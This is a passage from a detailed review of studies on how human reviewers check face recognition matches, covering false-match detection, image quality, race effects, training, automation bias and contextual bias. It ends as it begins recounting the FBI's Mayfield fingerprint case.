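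There is also some doubt about how much better experts are. *Solving the Border Control Problem*, a study of face matching by people with extraordinary face recognition skills, notes that students who take part for course credit may not try very hard. It describes an earlier comparison in which forensic experts beat students on all three tests but beat untrained colleagues from their own organisation on only one.

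### Wrong matches from current software

Most of these tests use pairs that researchers chose because they were difficult, but a reviewer of face recognition output specifically sees pairs of different people whom an algorithm has scored as a match. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, built a test from such pairs. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on photos of about 2,100 people and worked out the threshold each algorithm would need for a given false match rate. Then they sorted the wrong matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each would pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band for each algorithm.

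The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" it showed different people to "absolutely certain" it showed the same person. Nobody told them anything about the software or its decisions. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

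| Band of wrong matches (false match rate) | Wrong matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower security (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher security (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage is calculated from the published d′ and c. The reviewers' true positive rate was 0.67, so they rejected about a third of the correct matches.

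Untrained people caught about 79 percent of even the most convincing wrong matches. In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their results show that it fell from 91.5 percent to 79 percent, while the error rate more than doubled.

They also read the fall in c as reviewers demanding less evidence for the harder pairs, but the simpler explanation is that those pairs looked more alike. Reviewers are unlikely to have changed their standard, since the pairs came in random order and nobody knew which band a pair belonged to. All three bands also have the same true positive rate, so a higher false positive rate automatically lowers c by half as much as it lowers d′.

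The choice of algorithm mattered too, although all four were about equally accurate. In the strictest band, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the algorithm. That corresponds to accepting about 29 percent of the wrong matches from one algorithm and about 17 percent from each of the two best. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can spot an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes. That is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three wrong pairs per band, so one pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. The whole test contained 39 different pairs, and only six showed the same person. With 801 reviewers, the averages for these pairs are precise, but it is much less certain how well they apply to other faces.

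### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

A threshold removes the wrong matches that the algorithm scores as least similar. Raising it removes more, and the few that remain are mostly between people who really do resemble each other. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, an earlier study of reviewers and algorithms, contrasts this with the opposite error, where software fails to match two photos of one person. That often happens because of a mask, an injury or a bad picture, which a person can see at once. A reviewer is therefore better placed to correct a missed match than to reject a lookalike.

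Edakoth and colleagues present the reviewers' worse performance as a hidden risk of strict settings. But a strict setting also sends the reviewer far fewer wrong matches. For every million comparisons of different people, their error rates would give roughly these numbers:

| Threshold set to a false match rate of | Wrong matches sent to the reviewer | Wrong matches the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
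| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 |

The calculation treats the one match in a million that lies beyond the tested range as part of the strictest band. It probably overstates the errors for photos like these, because the researchers picked the hardest pairs in each band. Even so, far fewer wrong matches get past both the software and the reviewer at the strict setting. But an agency can't assume that the 91.5 percent detection rate from a loose setting still holds after it raises the threshold.

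A better algorithm has a similar effect on reviewers. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises a comparison by Clothier and colleagues (2024) of candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, people were worse both at picking the right person when he was on the list and at answering "none of these" when he wasn't, because the wrong faces looked more like the probe. Edakoth and colleagues' design could show only the second effect, since they used the same correct matches at every setting.

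The two findings agree, but a higher threshold loses some correct matches, while a better algorithm tends to put the right person on the list more often. A better algorithm can therefore improve the system as a whole even as it makes the reviewer's part harder. Because of this added difficulty, older studies of reviewers may overestimate how well people cope with current lists.

### The reviewer as a second filter

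Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are true and 100 are false, and a reviewer checks each of them with the accuracy that Edakoth and colleagues measured in the strictest band:

True matches accepted: 900 × 0.67 = 603

False matches accepted: 100 × 0.21 = 21

Of the 624 matches she accepts, 603 are true, or about 97 percent, up from 90 percent before the review. But she also rejects 376 matches, and 297 of those, nearly four out of five, are true. Overall, she is right about 682 of the 1,000 matches, while someone who approved everything would be right about 900.

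Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the people she rejects. Rejecting a correct match at an airport gate means an officer questions a genuine traveller, while in a burglary case it may mean the police lose their only lead. But if each false match she accepts could lead police to lock up an innocent person, preventing 79 false matches may well justify losing 297 leads.

The result also depends on how many of the matches were true to begin with. A review multiplies the odds that a match is true by the ratio of the two rates:

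odds after review = odds before review × (TPR / FPR)

For this reviewer the ratio is 0.67 / 0.21, or about 3.2. The second column below shows the same reviewer with a much worse set of matches:

| | 900 true, 100 false | 100 true, 900 false |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 603 | 67 |
| False matches accepted | 21 | 189 |
| Share of accepted matches that are true | 97% | 26% |
| True matches lost | 297 | 33 |

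A search of a large gallery can look more like the second column. In the earlier example of 40 million images, where one of about 41 candidates was the thief, if she approved a randomly chosen candidate, the chance that this candidate is the thief would rise from 2.4 percent to about 7 percent.

These figures describe one experiment, not reviewers in general. Its correct matches were the lowest-scoring ones that passed the strictest threshold, so reviewers would probably accept more than 67 percent of ordinary correct matches. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers readier to say "different". Trained examiners would probably do better. Other conditions made the task easier, since the volunteers compared one pair at a time instead of searching a candidate list, and every photo was a sharp, well-lit portrait.

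### Blurred pictures

A shop camera may capture a face with very few pixels. Merino and colleagues measured how this affects reviewers by shrinking one photo in each pair so that the eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart. They showed 320 pairs to 100 untrained people, with 15 seconds per pair. For comparison, the photos in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software had about 200 pixels between the eyes.

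| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The score of 35.9 percent is worse than guessing, probably because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. The row for 10 pixels is more worrying, because people were right about half the time but felt nearly as certain as they had with much better pictures. ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, was still right about 95 percent of the time on the same pairs. With images like these, a reviewer's agreement adds almost nothing to the algorithm's answer, and she is unlikely to realize this. Both people and the algorithm may do worse on real footage, since Merino and colleagues shrank clean mugshots, which lack the motion blur, bad lighting and odd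 angles of surveillance video.

Forensic experts also make mistakes, especially with poor images. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norell and colleagues in which experts were right 94 to 99 percent of the time with the best surveillance images and only 45 to 54 percent of the time with the worst.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match, began with a picture of the thief that the Michigan State Police rated as poor but used for a search anyway. One algorithm ranked Williams's expired driving licence photo ninth out of 243 candidates. His current licence photo was also in the gallery but didn't appear on the list, and a second algorithm returned neither photo. An analyst still reported several features consistent between Williams and the thief. Many people's features are consistent with a blurred image,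 so the absence of Williams's current photo from the results was probably better evidence than anything the analyst could see in the face.

### Faces of other races

People tend to be better at recognising faces of their own race. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* with 545 Americans, balanced between lighter and darker skin. Respondents were right 78.9 percent of the time when judging whether two photos showed the same person, and 68.3 percent of the time when finding a person among nine photos. When the faces matched the respondent's own skin type, accuracy was about 1 percent higher on pairs and 4.5 percent higher on the nine-photo task.

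The race and sex of the person in the photo made a bigger difference. On the nine-photo task, respondents found 78.3 percent of lighter-skinned men but 55.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The photos showed celebrities, though, and respondents may have recognised some of them, so part of the gap could come from who is famous in America.

Jeckeln and colleagues found no difference between Black and white participants, or between Black and white faces, but they had chosen pairs to be equally hard for everyone. Their result can't show that the effect is absent elsewhere. In the Australian passport test, people did slightly better with non-white faces (52.3 percent) than with white faces (48.1 percent). White and colleagues suggest that this was because most passport holders are white, which gave the software more white lookalikes to choose from.

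That explanation matters for the British police database, where the software returned wrong faces more often for Asian and Black people in the laboratory's test. A white officer checking those results may face more convincing lookalikes and be slightly worse at telling them apart. None of these studies measured the two effects together, so their combined harm is unclear.

### What training achieves

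The evidence that training helps reviewers is weaker than one might expect. Carragher and colleagues describe face matching as rather resistant to training. In 2015, White and colleagues noted that nobody had tested the existing training guidelines for facial comparison, and that some of the methods the guidelines recommended did not improve accuracy.

Some kinds of training help. Edakoth and colleagues cite an experiment in which beginners became more accurate after being told to concentrate on particular facial features. In other studies, feedback on whether each answer was right also improved accuracy. Both findings fit with how examiners work, since they compare features slowly and can discuss cases with other specialists. But we can't conclude that training caused the examiners' advantage. People who are good at the job may be more likely to choose it and stay in it, and none of these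 studies randomly assigned people to become examiners.

Selecting people who are already good at matching faces may improve accuracy more than a training course. In Towler and colleagues' study, seven super-recognisers with no forensic training scored 76 percent on the passport test, close to the examiners' 69 percent and far above the students' 46. An agency that selects this way would also have to watch for confident false positives. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their own work, and suggest adding known matches to real candidate lists to see how many the staff find. An agency could also add lists that it knows contain no match, and count how often staff pick a face anyway.

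## Does seeing the system's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

The people in those tests compared faces without seeing a software result, but working reviewers usually see one. An officer who supervises airport gates has the result on a screen. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates in order of similarity, each with a percentage that officers are sometimes told to disregard. Even a reviewer who sees no score knows that the software selected the face she is checking.

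### Four ways an answer could sway a reviewer

Suppose the software has matched the jacket thief to an innocent man with a scar on his chin, and the reviewer agrees. She may have settled for a weaker resemblance than she would normally accept. She may have looked mainly at features that agree, such as the ears and hairline. She may have stopped looking before she got to the chin, or she may not have compared the faces at all. The mistake is the same each time, but a researcher with the right measurements could tell the causes apart:

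| Effect of the answer | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| She demands less evidence | c falls and d′ stays the same |
| She attends to similarities | c falls, and her eye movements favour features that agree |
| She cuts short the search for differences | She decides faster, and d′ falls because she misses differences |
| She copies the answer | She says "same" even when the faces are plainly different |

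Most experiments report only d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells matching faces from non-matching ones, and c, which measures how much evidence she requires before calling a pair a match. These measures can't distinguish a label that makes every pair look more alike to her from one that lowers her standard, because c falls in both cases. To separate these effects, a researcher has to record where she looks, or remove the faces before showing her the system's answer.

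### Labels that students could not ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments, each with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of photos. Only 15 pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at passport control. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels themselves, making 60 percent right, 20 percent wrong and 20 percent "unresolved". The students knew that some labels were wrong.

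In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told them to check each pair carefully before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Instruction | Faces | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
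| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to ignore the labels still scored eight or nine points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. The gap was about twice as large for those who checked each pair. When the faces belonged to different people, a correct label hardly helped them, but a wrong "same" label lowered their accuracy to 48 percent. Mistaking two people for one can let an impostor through a gate or put an innocent person under suspicion.

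In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to make students trust the labels by giving feedback in the first of three blocks and showing wrong labels only in the last. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 25 points on pairs of the same person and by 39 points on pairs of different people. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only 30 judgements, one from each student.

Fysh and Bindemann suggest that students who had learned to trust the labels may have attended to them instead of the faces. If so, those students should also have become worse at telling faces apart.

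### A computer's answer and a person's

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that idea with 376 volunteers but excluded 33 for getting pairs of celebrities wrong. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a decision, "same person" or "different people", which some believed came from a computer and others believed came from a human reviewer. In fact, the researchers showed each pair with one label to half of these volunteers and with the opposite label to the rest, so the labels were right only half the time.

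| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed c but left d′ roughly the same. Howard and colleagues conclude that volunteers paid as much attention to the faces as before but changed how much evidence they required. But d′ was a little lower after a "same" label, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that volunteers may have paid slightly less attention.

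The same numbers also fit a different explanation. Suppose volunteers copied the label on 7 percent of pairs and compared the faces normally on the rest. Starting from the rates without a label, the false positive rate after "same person" would be:

0.07 + 0.93 × 0.19 = 0.25

That is exactly what Howard and colleagues found, and the other three rates match to within a percentage point. So these averages can't show whether everyone lowered their standard slightly or some people occasionally skipped the comparison.

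The experiment's results are clearer on the source of the label, which made little difference to how volunteers responded. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised the false positive rate by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers thought a computer had decided, and by 8.3 points when they thought a person had. The effects were similar even though 18 percent of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8 percent who said this of computers.

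This matters for British police because the investigating officer receives a face that both the software and a colleague have already picked out. The officer would face much the same problem if a person did the search instead of the software.

### When the reviewer is unsure

The label has more effect when people can see less of the face. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* repeated the experiment with 150 people and, for one group, covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask. Without masks, people mistook 16 percent of the different-person pairs labelled "different people" for the same person, and 21 percent of those labelled "same person". With masks, those figures were 13 and 33 percent. People were less accurate when judging masked faces but reported being just as certain.

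Occasional copying of the system's answer doesn't explain the masked result very well. Copying should raise true and false positives by the same amount, but the "same person" label raised true positives by only 7 points and false positives by 20. d′ was also lower after that label (0.67 compared with 1.19), as one would expect if people stopped looking for differences. But only 50 people saw the masked faces, and the confidence intervals for d′ overlap.

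Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, made the comparison harder by limiting the time. Their 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and answered after the faces disappeared. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own.

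People changed their answer 17.7 percent of the time after two seconds with a pair and 14.8 percent of the time after ten seconds. Confidence made a bigger difference. When the system was right, people who had been guessing changed their answer to match it on 30 percent of pairs, compared with 6.7 percent for those who had been "definitely" sure.

The system's answer appeared after the faces had left the screen, so it couldn't have changed where people looked or how long they searched. People gave up their own judgement, mostly when they had little confidence in it. An answer can therefore sway a reviewer without affecting how she examines the faces, though it may also affect this when the faces stay on the screen.

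Participants in Hua and colleagues' study were only slightly better than chance at deferring to the system when it was right and not when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, when they disagreed with the system, they deferred to it about half the time if it was right and about 40 percent of the time if it was wrong. Time pressure did not clearly make them accept more of its errors, but there were only two errors at each time limit, too few to settle the question.

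### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

All of these participants were members of the public. The main evidence from working experts is about fingerprints. Police search software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns the most similar prints in rank order, and an examiner decides whether any of them match. Dror and colleagues (2012) secretly shuffled these lists before giving them to examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

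The examiners' extra time on the top print suggests that they did not simply approve it, and that the ranking may have directed their attention. But people working down a list may look hardest at the first item even if no software has ranked it. A comparison with lists that examiners knew were in random order would show how much of the effect came from trust in the software.

It seems reasonable to infer that face examiners would behave in the same way as fingerprint examiners. Both work from ranked lists of lookalikes, and fingerprint examiners have at least as much training as most people who review face searches.

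### Is it a mistake to follow a better judge?

If the software is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 82 percent, the reviewer is wrong in most of their disagreements, so it is sensible for her to give the software's answer more weight. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to show that people rely on a machine too much, not just that they rely on it.

By that standard, people often rely on software too little. Carragher and Hancock (2023) found in five experiments that an accurate system improved most people's answers, but people using it still did worse than the system alone. Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed some of those results and found the same pattern in a new experiment. Hua and colleagues also found this pattern.

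| Experiment | People | Unaided | With the system's answer | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 2023 experiments | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| New experiment on trust (2024) | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Experiment on time pressure (2025) | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The researchers simulated the systems in the table by taking a real algorithm's answers and adding a few errors on the pairs it had found hardest. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real system's answers without changing them. The system got all 160 pairs right, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9 percent. Any of the 110 participants could have scored 100 percent by always agreeing with it, but none did.

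The bell-curve model of d′ and c gives an idea of how far a reviewer ought to follow the system. Suppose that a proportion *a* of the system's "same" verdicts are right, and that she only wants to be right as often as possible. Before she looks at the faces, the odds that they match are a / (1 − a). Her best criterion is then:

c = −ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *a* is 0.95 and her d′ is 1.3, about the level of Howard and colleagues' volunteers, her best c is about −2.3. If the system gave her 1,000 matches, 950 true and 50 false, she would reject about three of the false ones and two of the true ones.

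A reviewer who relies on the system exactly as much as its accuracy warrants will therefore accept almost all of its answers, because her own comparison is rarely convincing enough to outweigh its track record. The calculation also overstates how useful her check is, because it assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. In Mueller and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how alike two faces looked correlated moderately with the system's scores, so a pair that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other.

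The formula also allows another reading of the mask experiment. In both the masked and the unmasked group, the change in c between the two labels was about what we would expect if people thought the labels were right 55 percent of the time. On this reading, both groups trusted the software equally, but people who saw masked faces had less evidence of their own, so the same small amount of trust shifted their judgements further. Even that small amount was unwarranted, because the labels were random.

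### Catching the system's errors

A reviewer's job is to catch the system's errors, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well she does this because the errors are so few. If the goal were only to be right as often as possible, an organisation with a 95 percent accurate system and an 82 percent accurate reviewer could do without the reviewer.

In the 2024 experiment, each person judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the system's answer. The system was wrong on two of the second 40. The same pairs appeared without its answer for other participants, so the published figures show what difference the wrong answer made:

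| | All pairs correct | Pairs the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 95% | 0% |
| People unaided | 82% | 78% |
| People who saw the system's answer | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the system's answer made people more accurate overall but worse at catching the system's errors. On average, they corrected 1.1 of its two errors and overturned 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. They showed both what automation researchers call misuse (accepting a machine's errors) and disuse (rejecting its correct answers).

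Eight participants agreed with the system on every pair and scored 95 percent. Another eight corrected both of its errors but wrongly overturned two of its correct answers, so they also scored 95 percent. Average accuracy is therefore the same for both groups, even though the first group's review had no effect on the results. Fifteen people got every pair right, which shows that reviewers can correct the system's errors while keeping its correct answers. These people tended to be good at matching faces without help. Across the whole sample, people who trusted the system more did better with it.

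The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But they did worse on the two pairs that the system got wrong, answering an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for the distrustful group. Without the system's answer, both groups had averaged about 1.55 on those pairs. An employer who selects or trains reviewers for high accuracy when using the software may end up with people who catch fewer of its mistakes.

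These results also suggest that experiments that hide the software's decision may overstate how often people catch wrong matches. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, who saw no verdict, rejected 79 percent of the most convincing wrong matches. They would probably have rejected fewer if the screen had shown "same", but it is hard to say how many fewer, because the effect differed between experiments. A wrong "same" raised the false positive rate from 19 to 25 percent in Howard and colleagues' experiment, and from 31 to 52 percent among the students whom Fysh and Bindemann told to check each pair.

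The earlier calculation treated accepting a false match and rejecting a true one as equally bad. If the same reviewer ignored the system's verdict and kept c at zero, she would catch 37 of the 50 false matches and reject 245 of the 950 true ones. Under the same model, that is the right policy if accepting a false match is 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one, as someone might well think if a match could lead to an arrest.

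### Showing a score or a verdict

A reviewer could rely on the system more selectively if she knew when it was likely to be wrong. Mueller and colleagues tested this by showing 54 people the system's similarity score (from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5) and another 56 only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Each person judged every pair twice, before and after seeing the system's answer to it. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people.

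People who saw only verdicts and people who saw scores improved by about the same amount in d′. Those who saw only verdicts were more inclined to say "same" and missed more of the pairs that showed different people. Their confidence also rose as much after a match that barely passed the threshold as after one far above it. Those who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to 0.5.

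Mueller and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the score. Their evidence that scores made people more careful is stronger than their evidence that verdicts made people careless, because a third group, who did the task without any system, leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict group did in its unaided answers.

It is also uncertain whether scores help people catch errors, because this system made none. A score near the threshold is a useful warning, but some wrong matches score high. The identical twins in the National Physical Laboratory's test scored as high as two photos of one person, and a reviewer who saw that score would have had even less reason to doubt the match. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, random scores also changed how similar people rated the faces, but not which candidate they chose.

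### Why a police search is different

The error rates of the systems in these experiments ranged from zero to 50 percent. An airport gate is closest to the low end of that range. Fysh and Bindemann cite projections by Frontex, the EU border agency, that gates would accept an impostor in 0.1 percent of cases and reject 5 to 10 percent of genuine travellers. An officer would learn from experience that the gate's rejections are often mistaken but its acceptances almost never are. Howard and colleagues warn that officers could get into the habit of overruling rejections.

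Rare errors are also harder to notice. Mueller and colleagues describe a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the pairs showing different people when half of all pairs did so, and nearly half when only 10 percent did. An officer at the gates may go months without seeing an impostor and may have to supervise up to seven gates at once.

Wrong candidates are common in police searches. If half of a force's searches are for people who are not in the gallery, and the software always returns a fixed number of faces, the top candidate can be right in only about half of the searches, however good the software is.

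When *a* is 0.5, the formula gives a best c of zero, so the reviewer has no reason to relax her standard for someone because the software ranked them first. A candidate further down the list deserves more suspicion. In the earlier example of a gallery with 40 million images, a randomly chosen candidate had a 2.4 percent chance of being the thief. The best c for such a candidate is nearly 3, so the reviewer should accept almost nobody on looks alone.

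The laboratory comparison between people and the algorithm alone also doesn't apply directly here. In a face matching test, the algorithm can output "different", but software that returns a fixed list leaves a person to decide whether anyone on it matches. That person may still be the weakest part of the system. Reviewers made errors on about half of the lists, so White and colleagues suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark accuracy to estimate how the whole passport system performs.

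## Should the reviewer know anything else about the case?

Reviewers often know more about a candidate than the software's answer. Many systems also display what the database holds on each person, such as earlier arrests, and a detective who brings in a picture may mention that somebody has confessed. This information can change how alike the two faces look to the reviewer.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka describe two earlier demonstrations. Bressan and Dal Martello (2002) asked people how much an adult and a child resembled each other. People saw more resemblance when they believed the two were related, and that belief affected their ratings more than whether the two were actually related. Charman and colleagues (2009) showed mock investigators four suspects and a computerised composite picture of the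 criminal. The investigators thought the composite looked most like whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

Details of the case, like the software's answer, may lead a reviewer to expect a match and give more weight to the features that agree. The effect is strongest when the evidence is unclear, as frames from shop cameras often are. Dror and colleagues (2005) gave 27 students pairs of fingerprints, some with stories and photos of violent crimes. The stories made no difference when the prints were clear, but raised the share of "match" answers from 47 to 58 percent when the prints were ambiguous. The students always saw the pairs without stories first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the increase.

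### A criminal record beside an innocent face

Stewart and Kukucka tested this with simulated face searches. They recruited 156 American adults online to act as facial examiners and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose, leaving 149. Each person did two searches, each with a real surveillance picture of a suspect and three candidates. The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet, who presumably had nothing to do with the crime, so the right answer was always "none of them".

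In one search, the text beside the photos said that one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, a second was already in prison when the crime took place, and a third had served in the Coast Guard. In the other search, the candidates had similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers assigned all of this information at random.

| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of picks |
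|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The last column covers only people who picked someone (84 in the search with biographies and 110 in the search with scores). Among all participants, including those who picked no one, about 29 percent accused the man with the convictions and 13 percent accused the man from the Coast Guard.

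The man with the convictions received 43 of the 84 picks. If the biographies had made no difference, he would have received about 28. But nobody saw these faces without biographies, so his record may have led more people to accuse someone, or it may only have moved accusations to him from the other innocent men. He is worse off either way, but the total number of wrong matches rises only if more people accuse someone.

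The evidence that the record changed what people saw is weaker. The overall effect of the biographies on similarity ratings just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and one of Stewart and Kukucka's peer reviewers objected that they still interpreted it as a real effect. A direct comparison between the man with the convictions and the man from the Coast Guard was significant. Even so, some people may have picked the man with the convictions because he seemed more likely to be a robber, without finding his face much more similar. They were asked which man had committed the crime, and a criminal record has some bearing on that.

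The scores had the opposite effect, changing how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. The faces in the search with biographies were all Black and those in the search with scores were all white, so we can't conclude that a story biases people more than a number does. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have left more room for bias in the search with biographies. The scores were also close together. A score of 84 out of 100 still sounds like a good match, so nobody had a strong reason to reject that candidate.

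Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. At the end they had to say which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 (14 percent) made fewer than two errors. About 11 percent would have done so by guessing. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who did worse but kept everyone. They argue that inattention usually hides effects, so the real bias is probably larger. That is plausible for the criminal record, but inattention also makes the result for the man in prison hard to interpret. Twenty-two people picked him although he could not have been there, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and missed the date.

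No list contained a true match, so the experiment can't show whether the record made people worse at telling faces apart (a lower d′) or more willing to say "same" (a lower c). It also can't show how often the same information would have helped them find a guilty man.

The participants' lack of training is a smaller problem than it seems, because many real users have none either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

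### Does expertise protect?

Dror and Charlton (2006) ran the best-known test of experts. They secretly retested six experienced fingerprint examiners on eight pairs of prints each, all from real cases that the same examiner had judged years before. For half of the pairs, they also told the examiner something that contradicted the earlier decision. They said the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime if the examiner had called the prints a match, or had confessed if the examiner had ruled out a match.

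| What the examiner heard | Earlier "match" decisions changed | Earlier "no match" decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Something that contradicted the decision | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the second row, examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions, or 17 percent, which is the result that accounts of this study usually quote. They also changed 2 of 24 when they heard nothing, so the conditions differ by two decisions. One examiner made half of all the changes.

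Some examiners withdrew a correct match when they heard that the suspect had an alibi, but none changed a "no match" to a match when they heard that the suspect had confessed. Such a change could put an innocent person in prison, and twelve attempts are too few to rule it out. If a confession produced a false match 10 percent of the time, there would still be more than a one in four chance of seeing none in twelve attempts.

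A smaller study by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used a stronger suggestion. Each of five examiners received a pair of prints they had matched about five years earlier and was told they were a notorious mistaken match by the FBI. Three now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Again, the suggestion moved experts away from a correct match, and no comparison group received the prints without the suggestion.

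A DNA study looked at bias in the more dangerous direction, toward implicating a suspect. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from an American gang rape case in which one of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. The sample mixed several people's DNA, which made it much harder to interpret than DNA from one person. The original analysts, who knew about the deal, concluded that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor. The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts at a government laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

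The researchers did not control who knew about the deal, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. They compared one earlier conclusion with the opinions of 17 analysts who did not have the context, and one of the 17 reached the same conclusion. If the original analysts had also lacked the context and had judged like these 17, they would have had about a 6 percent chance of reaching it. A researcher who chose a case because its DNA result looked doubtful would also find this pattern, even if something other than bias had caused the result.

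Analysts can disagree widely even when they have no case information. Dror and Hampikian describe work by Butler at NIST, who sent the same mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' statistics for the same profiles ranged from 1 in 434,600 to more than 1 in a quadrillion.

None of these studies compares experts with beginners. Stewart and Kukucka knew of only one study that did, by van den Eeden and colleagues (2019), in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. But the participants examined a mock crime scene, which is quite different from comparing two faces. Experts may rely more on mental shortcuts, which could make them easier to mislead, but facial examiners are more cautious than untrained people about calling two faces the same.

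Experts are probably not immune to the effects of context, and nobody knows how much less vulnerable they are than non-experts, if at all. Their skill may protect them indirectly, because context has the most effect on difficult comparisons and experts find fewer comparisons difficult, though agencies also send them the difficult ones.

### The fingerprint from Madrid

The FBI's arrest of Brandon Mayfield shows how different kinds of information can mislead experts at different points in one case. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated the case and published its findings in 2006.

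In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI's software searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print from the bag and decided that it belonged to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

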